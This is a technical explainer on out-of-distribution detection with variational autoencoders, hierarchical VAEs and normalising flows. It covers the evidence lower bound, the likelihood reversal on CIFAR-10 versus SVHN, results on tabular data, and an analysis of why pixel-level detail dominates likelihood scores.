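# Anomaly detection with deep generative models: pixel likelihood and high-level latent statistics

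## The detection task, latent-variable models and the variational bound

Anomaly detection, or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. One approach trains a deep generative model, a neural network that learns the probability distribution of its training data, and flags new inputs that the model gives a low likelihood. This often fails on images because such models can give pictures from an unrelated dataset a higher likelihood than normal ones. One proposed remedy computes the anomaly score from the upper layers of a model with several layers of hidden variables.

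### The task

The builder of an anomaly detector has only normal examples, with no class labels and no examples of anomalies. From these, the builder fits a score S(x), which assigns a real number to any input x, and sets a threshold. The detector flags a new input if its score lies beyond the threshold. If the score is a likelihood, low values are suspicious, so it is convenient to flip the sign and let high scores mark anomalies.

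Many published detectors use more information than this. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, sort detectors by their assumptions into those that need class labels for the normal data, those that need examples or prior knowledge of the anomalies, and those that need neither. Only the last group solves the task as stated. Havtorn et al. object to the others because each assumption builds in a bias about what anomalies look like, which may hurt performance on unforeseen anomalies.

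The statistical approach is older than deep learning. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) identified novel input data as an important potential source of error in industrial neural networks. He described a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty and demonstrated it on the monitoring of oil flow in multiphase pipelines. Havtorn and colleagues credit that paper with the usual argument for using a density model to detect OOD inputs, which is that these inputs come from regions where the learned density has little or no support, so the model should assign them a low likelihood. Maximum-likelihood training raises the density on normal examples, and because a density integrates to one, less probability remains for all other inputs combined. However, the training objective contains only normal data, so it does not fix the density at any particular abnormal input.

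A classifier does not provide a comparable quantity. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of class C given an input x is p(x|C) p(C) / p(x). Bishop (1995) notes in *Neural Networks* that the denominator acts as a normalising factor that makes the class probabilities sum to one. Because they also sum to one for a novel input, they do not reveal whether p(x) is low. This is consistent with the well-known tendency of deep classifiers to assign OOD inputs to familiar classes with high confidence.

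Other early work took the same approach. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) grew a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped densities, on "normal" system states and used it to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording. In *Novelty detection in jet engines*, Tarassenko, Nairac and colleagues considered the density p(x) of the training data the best statistical description of normality, and set out to model the vibration spectra of engines that way. Their x was a vector of features or parameters extracted from the data, so someone had already decided which properties of an engine matter, a choice that nobody makes for a model that works on raw pixels.

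### Latent variables, encoder and decoder

A generative model describes how data could have arisen. A latent variable, written z, is part of the model but never appears in the dataset. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, assume that a value of z is drawn from a prior distribution p(z), and the observation x is then drawn from a conditional distribution p(x|z). In their example, the prior is a standard Gaussian and a neural network computes the parameters of p(x|z). For a picture of a shoe, z might hold the outline and the shade, although the model does not require any coordinate of z to match a named property.

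The likelihood of an image is then an average over every value that z might have had:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

This integral has no closed-form solution when a neural network defines p(x|z). Estimating it by sampling z from the prior is impractical, because very few samples make a given image probable. The true posterior p(z|x) = p(x,z) / p(x), the distribution of z given x, is also intractable because its denominator is p(x).

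The variational autoencoder (VAE) gets around both problems with a second network, q(z|x), which approximates the posterior. This network is called the encoder, inference network, recognition model or approximate posterior, and the network that computes p(x|z) is called the decoder. For each input, the encoder returns the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian over z. Older variational methods ran a separate optimisation for every data point. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, stress that a VAE shares one encoder across all data points, so inference takes a single pass through a network. That suits a detector, which has to score inputs as they arrive.

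The decoder returns a probability distribution over images, and its form depends on the data. Havtorn and colleagues use a Bernoulli distribution (each pixel is on or off with some probability) for greyscale images converted to black and white. For colour photographs they use a discretised mixture of logistic distributions, which gives a probability to each possible pixel intensity.

### The variational bound

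Since p(x) itself is out of reach, the VAE works with a lower bound on its logarithm. The derivation takes one trick and one inequality. The trick is to multiply and divide by q(z|x) inside the integral, which turns it into an average over z drawn from the encoder, written E_q. The inequality is Jensen's: for a concave function such as the logarithm, the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. Hence

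log p(x) = log ∫ p(x,z) dz = log E_q[ p(x,z) / q(z|x) ] ≥ E_q[ log p(x,z) − log q(z|x) ]

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Writing p(x,z) as p(x|z) p(z) splits it into two parts:

ELBO(x) = E_q[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first part is the reconstruction term. It measures how probable the original pixels are under the decoder after a trip through the encoder. The second part is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two distributions, which is never negative and is zero only when they coincide. It charges the model for every departure of the encoder's output from the prior. When both distributions are Gaussian, as in the 2013 example, the charge has a simple formula, a sum over the coordinates of z:

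KL = ½ Σ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ² )

An encoder that returned μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image would pay nothing, and would also tell the decoder nothing.

How much does the bound lose? The 2019 introduction by Kingma and Welling derives it without Jensen's inequality and so obtains the exact shortfall:

log p(x) − ELBO(x) = KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

The bound is tight when the encoder matches the true posterior. For example, suppose z takes two values with probability ½ each, and an input x has probability 0.8 under the first value and 0.2 under the second. Then p(x) = 0.5 and log p(x) = −0.693. An encoder that assigns probability ½ to each value for every input has a KL term of zero, but its reconstruction term, and so its ELBO, is −0.916. The true posterior assigns the two values probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. An encoder that matches it has a reconstruction term of −0.500 and a KL term of 0.193,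 so its ELBO is −0.693, which equals log p(x).

The gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood can differ between inputs, which matters for anomaly detection. Training tightens the bound on normal data, the only data the encoder receives during training. A low ELBO on an anomalous image may therefore reflect a low likelihood, a poor posterior approximation from the encoder, or both, and the ELBO alone does not show which.

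Training adjusts both networks together to raise the ELBO by stochastic gradient ascent. Estimating the average over z requires random draws, and a gradient cannot pass through a random draw directly. VAEs therefore compute z = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian, so that the gradient can reach μ and σ. Kingma and Welling found in their 2013 experiments that one draw per example was enough if each training batch was large (e.g. 100 examples). The same sampling makes the ELBO estimate noisy at scoring time, and averaging over several draws reduces the noise.

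### Stacking latent layers

A single latent variable limits how well a VAE can fit complicated data such as natural photographs. One way to extend it is a stack of latent layers, z1 to zL, with z1 next to the pixels and zL at the top. Maaløe, Fraccaro and colleagues (2019), in *BIVA*, write the generative model as

p(x, z1, …, zL) = p(x|z1) · p(z1|z2) · … · p(z(L−1)|zL) · p(zL)

Generation runs from right to left along this product. The model draws zL from a standard Gaussian, then each lower layer given the one above, and finally the image given z1. Each factor such as p(z1|z2) is a conditional prior, the model's own distribution of a lower layer when it knows the higher one and has not looked at any image. (Authors number the layers differently: the opening chapter of the 2019 introduction puts zL next to the pixels.)

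The encoder has to infer all L layers from x, and it can go through them in two orders. Bottom-up inference starts at the pixels and climbs:

q(z1, …, zL|x) = q(z1|x) · q(z2|z1) · … · q(zL|z(L−1))

Here the top layer learns about the image only through the sampled values of all the layers beneath it. Top-down inference begins at the top and descends, in the same order as generation:

q(z1, …, zL|x) = q(zL|x) · q(z(L−1)|zL, x) · … · q(z1|z2, x)

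The x in every factor is essential. The Ladder VAE introduced this arrangement, in which a deterministic network first carries information from the image up to every level, and sampling then proceeds downwards. Maaløe and colleagues explain that the upper layers receive less noisy inputs because information about the image can skip the sampled layers below. The upper layers are then less likely to suffer posterior collapse, in which a layer's inferred distribution matches its prior and the layer carries no information. The downward path can also share parameters with the generative model.

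BIVA, the Bidirectional-Inference Variational Autoencoder, combines bottom-up and top-down inference. It splits every layer except the top one into two halves and infers one half bottom-up and the other top-down. Its generative model also has skip connections, so each layer depends on all the layers above it, not just the nearest one.

The formula for the ELBO stays the same, with z now standing for the whole stack of latent layers. To estimate the bound, a program samples the layers one by one in the encoder's order, then evaluates log p(x,z) − log q(z|x) at the sampled values.

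Two other families of generative model, autoregressive models and normalising flows, need no variational bound. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN puts the pixel values in a fixed order and multiplies together the probability of each value given those before it. A normalising flow such as Glow uses an invertible network to map the image to a variable of the same size with a simple density. It then corrects for the stretching of space with the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of the network's partial derivatives.

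### Bits per dimension

Log-likelihoods of whole images are large and depend on the image size, so papers usually divide them out. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. For an image of height h, width w and c colour channels,

bits per dimension = −log p(x) / ( h × w × c × ln 2 )

Maaløe and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign, though the values they report are positive. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the divisor is about 2,129. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 intensities would need 8 bits per dimension, or about 17,035 nats for the image. BIVA reaches 3.12 on the photographs of CIFAR-10, which is about 6,640 nats. Small differences in bits per dimension correspond to large differences in likelihood. For an image of this size, a difference of 0.1 bits per dimension is 213 nats,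 or a likelihood ratio of e^213.

Lower bits per dimension are better and mean a higher likelihood. Because the ELBO lies below the log-likelihood, it gives an upper bound on the bits per dimension. The 3.12 for BIVA is such a bound, whereas the 2.92 that the same paper lists for the autoregressive PixelCNN++ is exact. Preprocessing also affects the figures. On pictures of clothing, Havtorn and colleagues report 0.420 bits per dimension for their hierarchical VAE and 2.96 for Glow, but the two figures are not comparable because their model learned from black-and-white versions of the images, which are easier to model.

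### AUROC and FPR80

Testing a detector requires known anomalies, even though the detector learned without any. Most studies report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies the detector catches against the share of normal inputs it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves across its range. The area is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input.

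Suppose five normal images score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and five anomalies score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. There are 25 ways to pair an anomaly with a normal image, and the anomaly has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84. An uninformative score would give an AUROC near 0.5. Negating the scores would give 0.16, and a value that far below 0.5 means the score carries information but ranks the two groups in reverse.

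The AUROC covers all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. The false positive rate at 80% true positives (FPR80) is measured at a single threshold, and lower values are better, whereas a good AUROC is close to 1. In the example, catching four of the five anomalies requires flagging every score of 6 or more. This also flags one of the five normal images, the one that scored 8, so the FPR80 is 0.2. Catching the fifth anomaly as well would raise the false positive rate to 0.4.

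### The image sets

In the standard experiment, researchers train a model on one public image set and score held-out images from that set alongside images from another. Havtorn and colleagues use equal numbers of each, taking all of the smaller set and a random sample of the larger.

Two pairs of image datasets recur, and a person could tell the datasets in either pair apart at a glance. FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags, is usually paired with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in the same format. CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, is usually paired with SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a set of colour crops of digits on buildings.

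Maaløe and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, both as normal data for a model trained at 64 by 64 pixels and as a source of anomalies for a model of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is a much harder test for a model of CIFAR-10 because its photographs have the same size and style but come from a hundred other categories. This makes it a near-OOD set for CIFAR-10, since the anomalies share the local texture and colour of the normal data and differ only in the kind of object shown.

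## Scoring inputs with the variational bound, and how it fails

The simplest detector built from a VAE uses the negative ELBO as its anomaly score, S(x) = −ELBO(x). Testing it on a pair of image sets takes four steps:

1. Train the model on the training split of the normal set and nothing else.
2. Compute the ELBO of each held-out normal image.
3. Compute the ELBO of each image in the anomaly set, with the same preprocessing and the same number of draws of the latent variables.
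4. Plot the two groups of values as histograms on one axis, and compute the AUROC.

The normal images must be held out from training because a model usually fits its training images slightly better than new images from the same source. As a control, Havtorn and colleagues compared the training and test splits of the normal data. The AUROC was close to chance for FashionMNIST (0.476), CIFAR-10 (0.485) and MNIST (0.488). For SVHN it was 0.599, so an AUROC of about 0.6 from that model would be weak evidence that it detects anomalies.

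The histograms are useful because a few extreme images can shift an average, and two groups with different averages can still overlap heavily.

### Likelihoods in the wrong order

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, ran this test on a normalising flow, an autoregressive model and a VAE. Most of their experiments used a version of Glow small enough to fit on one graphics processor. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST averaged 2.958 bits per dimension on held-out clothing images and 1.833 on MNIST digits. One trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 on held-out photographs and 2.389 on the house numbers of SVHN. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so both models gave the anomalies a higher likelihood than the normal data, by more than one bit per dimension. This result is called a reversal in the rest of this section.

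The histograms showed the whole distribution of anomalies shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images could not have caused the result. The same thing happened with SVHN when the normal data were CelebA faces. When the normal data were ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, Glow gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by a large margin for SVHN and a modest one for the other two. For PixelCNN and the VAE, Nalisnick and colleagues published histograms without averages, and these showed the reversal on both standard pairs. They left out generative adversarial networks because there was no settled way to evaluate their likelihood.

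They then tried several changes that might have removed the problem:

- **Stopping the training early.** The curves for CIFAR-10 and SVHN never crossed during training, so no earlier checkpoint would have ranked the two sets correctly.
- **Averaging several models.** Five Glow models with different initial parameters, with their likelihoods averaged, gave nearly identical results to one.
- **Removing the volume term.** Of the two terms in Glow's log-likelihood, the log-density of the transformed image was slightly lower on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but the log-determinant was much higher. This made the determinant the obvious suspect. However, a Glow restricted to transformations with the same determinant for every image still preferred SVHN.

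Under the CIFAR-10 model, a uniform grey image needed 0.589 bits per dimension, far fewer than any real dataset, while random noise needed 15.773, nearly twice as many as uniform guessing. Moving the pixels of real CIFAR-10 and SVHN images towards mid-grey also raised their likelihood. A detector based on this model would reject noise but accept a uniform grey image as more normal than any photograph it was trained on.

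Montazeran and Köthe (2025) reproduced this finding in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, and both times it gave SVHN a higher likelihood than the normal images. They describe the effect as especially pronounced when the normal images are more complex than the anomalies.

### Hierarchical VAEs show the same reversal

A deep stack of latent layers does not improve detection on CIFAR-10 when the score is the plain ELBO, even though its upper layers could represent the content of an image. The table gives averages for four models trained on CIFAR-10. The last column is the difference between the two datasets, multiplied by the 3,072 values in an image.

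| Model | CIFAR-10 (bits/dim) | SVHN (bits/dim) | Difference per image (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues | 3.464 | 2.389 | 3,302 |
| Hierarchical VAE, Havtorn and colleagues | 3.74 | 2.62 | 3,441 |
| BIVA with 10 layers, Havtorn and colleagues | 3.46 | 2.35 | 3,410 |
| BIVA with 15 layers, Maaløe and colleagues | 3.12 | 2.28 | 2,580 |

A lossless compression scheme built on a model uses about −log₂ p(x) bits to encode an image x. For the BIVA in the last row, that is about 9,585 bits for an average CIFAR-10 photograph and 7,004 for an average SVHN crop. The difference of 2,580 bits is a likelihood ratio of 2^2580, or about 10^777, in favour of SVHN, which the model was not trained on. This 15-layer BIVA is the best density model of the four and has the smallest difference, but it is still far from ranking the two datasets correctly.

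The looseness of the bound seems unlikely to explain the reversal. It varies between images, so the true likelihoods could in principle be in the right order, but only if the bound were at least 2,580 bits looser on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN, even though the encoder learned from CIFAR-10. An importance-weighted bound is tighter than the ELBO because it averages p(x,z)/q(z|x) over many draws before taking the logarithm. With 1,000 draws, Maaløe and colleagues lowered their CIFAR-10 figure from 3.12 to 3.08, a difference of only about 120 bits per image. This does not measure the remaining looseness, but Glow does not use a bound and shows the same reversal.

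Havtorn and colleagues also report how well the score separates individual images, with their hierarchical VAE reaching an AUROC of 0.083 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The SVHN image therefore has the higher likelihood in about 92% of pairs, and catching 80% of the SVHN images would require flagging 97.4% of the normal CIFAR-10 images. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the AUROC is 0.268. The averages for these two datasets are closer, at 0.420 and 0.317 bits per dimension, a difference of about 81 bits for a 784-pixel image. Their histograms also overlap much more than those of flows and autoregressive models.

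### The result depends on the pair

The failure disappears when the two datasets swap roles. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood, and one trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST a lower likelihood. The hierarchical VAE of Havtorn and colleagues behaves the same way, and they tested it on several more anomaly sets. In the table, notMNIST contains letters in many typefaces, KMNIST contains cursive Japanese characters, Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets, and SmallNORB contains photographs of toys. "Inverted" means black and white are exchanged. All figures use likelihood bounds with 1,000 importance samples.

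| Normal data | Anomalies | AUROC | FPR80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.083 | 0.974 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.004 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot, inverted | 0.261 | 0.879 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.268 | 0.882 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 0.690 | 0.554 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.898 | 0.166 |
| FashionMNIST | notMNIST | 0.916 | 0.116 |
| FashionMNIST | SmallNORB | 0.982 | 0.000 |
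| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| MNIST | Omniglot, inverted | 0.862 | 0.205 |

The two Omniglot rows for the FashionMNIST model use the same characters, with black and white exchanged in one. A person would call both versions equally foreign to a collection of clothes, but the exchange lowers the AUROC from 0.898 to 0.261. Havtorn and colleagues made the inverted versions because the mostly white originals were artificially easy to tell from FashionMNIST. At least part of the success on the original Omniglot therefore reflects brightness, and the 0.898 is weak evidence that the model detected the unfamiliar objects.

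Reversing the score to flag images whose likelihood is too high is not a reliable fix. It would raise 0.083 to 0.917 on SVHN but lower 0.916 to 0.084 on notMNIST, and the builder of a detector does not know in advance which kind of anomaly will arrive. Benchmark choice is risky for the same reason. Someone who tested the ELBO only with MNIST or SVHN as normal data would conclude that it works almost perfectly.

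### BIVA ranks FashionMNIST and MNIST correctly

One result does not fit the pattern. Maaløe and colleagues trained a six-layer BIVA on FashionMNIST and used the ELBO to estimate average negative log-likelihood. The estimates were 94.05 nats for held-out clothing and 128.60 for MNIST, so the digits were less likely, as they should be. They contrasted this with the flow-based models of Nalisnick et al. and concluded that BIVA can detect these anomalies with the standard ELBO. But the later hierarchical VAE, from a group that shares an author with the BIVA paper, gives the opposite order on the same datasets, with averages of about 228 for clothing and 172 for digits after conversion to nats.

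The figures from the two experiments differ about three times as much for clothing as for digits. BIVA encodes a FashionMNIST image in 134 fewer nats than the other model, and an MNIST digit in about 44 fewer.

Preprocessing is one possible explanation. Havtorn and colleagues binarized FashionMNIST dynamically, turning each pixel white at random with a probability equal to its grey level and drawing afresh each time. This adds noise that no model can predict. A mid-grey pixel becomes a coin flip and adds at least 0.693 nats to the expected loss, whereas a fully black or white pixel adds nothing. Clothes contain large grey areas and MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so dynamic binarization raises the loss far more for clothes than for digits. The 134 nats equal the loss from about 194 coin-flip pixels, a quarter of the image, which is a plausible amount of grey for a shirt.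 Maaløe and colleagues also scored FashionMNIST as binary images but do not state how they binarized it. If they used a fixed threshold, most garments would have become plain silhouettes, which are easy to predict.

The architectures differ as well. The lowest latent layer of the hierarchical VAE is a grid of 14 × 14 positions with 8 values each, or 1,568 numbers for a picture of 784 pixels. This is more than enough to record local detail at each position, whatever the picture shows. The latent layers of the six-layer BIVA are short vectors with no spatial grid, ranging from 48 dimensions at the bottom to 8 at the top. This model has to rely more on what it has learned about the shapes of clothes, so it may represent digits poorly. The CIFAR-10 version of BIVA fits this account, since its latent layers are spatial grids and it shows the reversal.

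Preprocessing seems more likely to be the main cause, because it directly explains why the clothing figures changed so much more. But both explanations could contribute, and neither paper reports training both architectures on identically binarized images, which would separate the two effects. BIVA's correct ranking also compares only averages. The published figures do not include an AUROC for this pair, so we can't tell how many individual digits the ELBO would have caught.

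### Tabular data

The reversal appears to happen mostly with images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested likelihood scores on all 47 tabular datasets of ADBench, a public collection of anomaly detection problems. They trained NICE, a simple normalising flow, on half of the normal rows of each table, tested it on the other half together with all the anomalies, and repeated this ten times. They compared it with 13 other detectors, six classical and seven based on deep learning.

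The flow had the highest mean AUROC, 0.8575, ahead of 0.8363 for the best competitor. It scored below 0.6 on five datasets and below 0.5 on only one, yeast (0.4652). The absolute values are probably somewhat optimistic for every method, because Kim and colleagues chose each method's configuration by its mean AUROC over these same datasets, which requires labelled anomalies. This has little effect on the contrast with images, where they cite an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

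They also propose a definition of failure that allows for hard datasets. A likelihood score fails on a dataset if more than a share β of the competing detectors beat it and the smallest margin among those winners exceeds γ. With β from 8/13 to 12/13 and γ from 0.3 to 0.6, none of the 47 datasets met both conditions. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a single competitor that barely beats the flow keeps the smallest margin below γ. On yeast, seven of the 13 competitors did better, the closest by only 0.0002. It is more convincing that no competitor beat the flow by more than 0.1663 on any dataset. That largest margin was also on yeast, where eight competitors scored below 0.5, so the dataset itself is difficult.

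Why should tables be different? Kim and colleagues point first to the number of dimensions. Most ADBench tables have fewer than 100 features, against 3,072 values for a CIFAR-10 image. Let P be the distribution of normal data and Q that of anomalies, and write H for entropy, roughly the number of bits that an ideal code needs per example. If the model has learned P perfectly, then

E_P[log p(x)] − E_Q[log p(x)] = KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P)

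The average likelihoods are reversed when the right-hand side is negative, i.e. when H(P) − H(Q) > KL(Q‖P). The divergence lowers the anomalies' average likelihood relative to the training data's because they are unfamiliar, while the entropy difference raises it because they are simpler. The Glow results give a rough estimate of both terms. A Glow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN, and the model trained on CIFAR-10 needs only 0.332 more, which is the estimate of the divergence. The entropy difference is about 3.464 − 2.057 = 1.407.

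For independent features, Kim and colleagues prove that if the condition for a reversal holds, a lower bound on the left-hand side falls linearly with the number of dimensions. This allows the reversal to worsen as dimensions are added, but they guarantee that it does only under a stronger condition on each dimension. They also tested the idea on images by training a flow on fewer and fewer components from independent component analysis, which rewrites an image as a list of approximately independent components. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and SVHN as anomalies, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. With the roles swapped, it fell from 0.993 to 0.862. Using fewer components weakened the effect in both directions, but dimensionality can't be the whole explanation, because even with 30 components the score usually ranked SVHN as more normal than CIFAR-100.

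Their second factor is correlation between features. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so images occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Kim and colleagues estimated this intrinsic dimension and divided it by the number of features. The ratio was at most 0.02 for four image datasets and between 0.39 and 0.81 for four example tables. It was below 0.5 for 82% of the 28 tables where the flow did not come first or second, but this is hard to interpret without the share for the other 19 tables. The evidence for correlation is therefore weaker than the evidence for dimension.

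The tabular result also helps explain the older literature, because the early jet-engine detectors used extracted features that were much closer to these tables than to raw pixels. The result transfers less directly to VAEs, whose bound adds its own error, and Kim and colleagues did not test a VAE scored by its ELBO.

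## Why pixel-level detail dominates the bound

The ELBO can rank anomalies correctly only if its reconstruction term or its KL term separates them from normal images. Maaløe and colleagues suggested that the lower latent layers contribute most to the reconstruction term, which therefore emphasizes low-level statistics. Havtorn and colleagues extended this argument to both terms. In their view, the ELBO mostly measures low-level features, and an image of a digit among images of clothes is unusual only in its high-level features.

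The dominance of pixel-level detail alone would explain an AUROC near 0.5, because the score would be unaffected by unfamiliar content. To explain the reversed scores, we must also assume that the local detail of the anomalies is easier to model than that of the normal data. SVHN is consistent with this assumption because its crops are smoother than CIFAR-10 photographs.

### The reconstruction term

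In the grey-scale model of Havtorn and colleagues, the lowest layer z1 has eight numbers for every block of four pixels, which is enough to record the pixels whatever object they belong to. If z1 does this, p(x|z1) is high for both familiar and unfamiliar images, so any detection has to come from the KL term.

Havtorn and colleagues passed MNIST digits through a model trained on FashionMNIST. The model reconstructed the digits about as well as it reconstructed clothes. They then repeated the test but drew the lower layers from the conditional prior, so that only the upper layers depended directly on the image. The more layers they drew from the prior, the more the reconstructed digits looked like clothing.

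A BIVA trained on CelebA faces behaved similarly when given face images. As more layers relied on the prior, a pair of sunglasses turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared, and a man with long hair became a woman with long hair. The upper layers kept the general type of face, while the unusual details depended on the lower layers.

These pictures show that the decoder can produce things that were not in its training data, provided that z1 comes from the image. But Havtorn and colleagues do not report the distribution of log p(x|z1) for the two datasets, so we can't tell how well the reconstruction term still separates them.

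### Counting dimensions in the KL term

For a model with three layers and bottom-up inference, the KL term splits into one part per layer:

KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) = E_q[ log q(z1|x)/p(z1|z2) + log q(z2|z1)/p(z2|z3) + log q(z3|z2)/p(z3) ]

(Havtorn and colleagues print the ratios the other way up, which gives minus the KL term.) Each distribution is a Gaussian with independent coordinates, so each log-ratio is itself a sum over the coordinates of its layer. Other things being equal, a layer with more coordinates contributes more. The sizes are very unequal:

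| Model | z1 | z2 | z3 | Share of coordinates in z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-scale images | 1,568 | 16 | 8 | 0.5% |
| Colour images | 32,768 | 4,096 | 32 | 0.09% |

(The main text of the paper gives the colour model four layers, but the appendix lists sizes for only three.)

A layer's share of the coordinates can differ from its share of the KL term, because a coordinate contributes nothing if its inferred distribution matches its conditional prior, and a large layer may have many such coordinates. Suppose each coordinate of z3, the top layer, contributed 1 nat and each coordinate of z1, the lowest, only 0.05 nats. The top layer would then contribute 8 nats, roughly 9% of the total, and the lowest would contribute 78. The lowest layer would still dominate, though by much less than the table suggests.

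The AUROC depends only on how the scores of different images compare, so the average size of a layer's contribution has no effect on it. If z1 contributed exactly 78 nats for every image, it would not change the ranking. The lowest layer causes trouble because its contribution varies between images. As a rough calculation, suppose the contribution of each coordinate varies independently between images with standard deviation s. The total for the 1,568 coordinates of z1 then has a standard deviation of √1568 × s, or about 40s. An anomaly would have to raise the contribution of each of the eight top coordinates by about 5s to shift the score by that much. In real images the coordinates of z1 are not independent, since a smooth picture takes few nats to encode almost everywhere, and this makes the total for z1 vary even more.

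The number of dimensions in z1 explains its large weight in the bound, but not which dataset it favours. The part for z1 compares the inferred distribution with p(z1|z2), which depends on the layers above. If the upper layers represent a digit as some kind of garment, the conditional prior will predict a garment's local detail, and the part for z1 should then be large because the digit's detail is different. A high-level mismatch can therefore appear in the lowest layer, where the many coordinates would amplify it. In the FashionMNIST model, the total negative bound was about 56 nats lower for a digit than for a garment, so any penalty of this kind was too small to offset the simplicity of the digits.

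### The change-of-variables argument

In Appendix C of their paper, Havtorn and colleagues try to extend the argument from the bound to the exact likelihood. They make four assumptions:

- The decoder is deterministic. It computes the image as x = f(zL), with no randomness in any lower layer.
- The function f is a chain of maps f_L, …, f_1, where f_i takes a vector of d_i numbers to one of d_(i−1) numbers.
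- The layers never get narrower on the way down to the pixels: d_0 ≥ d_1 ≥ … ≥ d_L, where d_0 is the size of the image. This is the bottleneck assumption.
- The decoder can produce the image x exactly.

As in a normalising flow, the density of the image is then the density of zL, corrected for how much the maps stretch space. With J_i for the Jacobian of f_i, the formula in the appendix is

log p(x) = log p(zL) − ½ Σ log det( J_iᵀ J_i )

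Havtorn and colleagues expect the determinant of a d × d matrix to be of order λ^d for some positive λ. The layer next to the pixels is the widest, so its determinant should dominate the sum. To make this more precise, they assume that the entries of each Jacobian are independent Gaussians with mean zero. J_iᵀ J_i then follows a Wishart distribution, which they use to derive each layer's expected contribution.

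The appendix's density formula fails when a layer is narrower than the one below it, which the bottleneck assumption allows. The appendix defines J_i as a d_i × d_(i−1) matrix, so J_iᵀ J_i is a d_(i−1) × d_(i−1) matrix of rank at most d_i. If d_i is smaller than d_(i−1), this matrix is singular and its determinant is zero. For the step from 8 to 16 dimensions, J_iᵀ J_i is a 16 × 16 matrix of rank at most 8, so its log-determinant is minus infinity and the formula gives an infinite density. The result for Gaussian Jacobians has the same problem because it only holds if d_i is greater than d_(i−1), the reverse of a bottleneck.

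Transposing the Jacobian fixes the singularity, since J_iᵀ J_i is then a d_i × d_i matrix and usually has a positive determinant. But the formula still fails, because when maps change dimension, the stretching of a chain of them is not the product of their separate determinants. For example, let the top variable be a single number t. The first map sends t to (t, 0), and the second sends (a, b) to (a, 10b, 0). Together they send t to (t, 0, 0), which stretches nothing, so the correction factor should be 1. The layer-by-layer formula gives 1/10 because it counts the stretching of b, even though b is always 0 in the first map's output.

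A correct calculation follows only the d_L directions that start at the top layer and measures how much each map stretches them. In the grey-scale model, these are the same eight directions at every layer, so the lowest layer's size no longer gives it an advantage. The trained models also violate the bottleneck assumption, since z1 has 1,568 coordinates for an image of 784 pixels. Appendix C therefore does not establish that low-level features dominate the exact likelihood. The argument about the KL term does not depend on that appendix.

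### Pixel variance in flows

Nalisnick and colleagues took a different mathematical route, which applies to flows and requires no latent hierarchy. Let P be the distribution of the normal data and Q that of the anomalies. They approximate log p(x) by a second-order Taylor expansion around a point x0, average it over each distribution and subtract. If both distributions have their mean at x0, the first-order terms cancel and leave

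E_Q[log p(x)] − E_P[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{ H (Σ_Q − Σ_P) }

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x0, Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). If log p curves downwards around the average image, the dataset with the smaller spread gets the higher likelihood.

They evaluate this for the constant-volume version of Glow, whose determinant is the same for every image. With a Gaussian latent density of variance σ², CIFAR-10 as normal data and SVHN as anomalies, the difference becomes

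(1 / 2σ²) × ( 12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃² )

The three numbers are the amounts by which the pixel variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN in each colour channel, summed over all positions in the image. The α's depend on the network's weights but appear only as squares, so the expression can't be negative, and the formula predicts that SVHN will have at least as high a likelihood as CIFAR-10 whatever the weights are. This agrees with the failure of early stopping and of averaging several models. Nalisnick and colleagues describe this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller variance. The same reasoning matches the order of the likelihoods under a model trained on ImageNet, the dataset with the largest variance of those compared.

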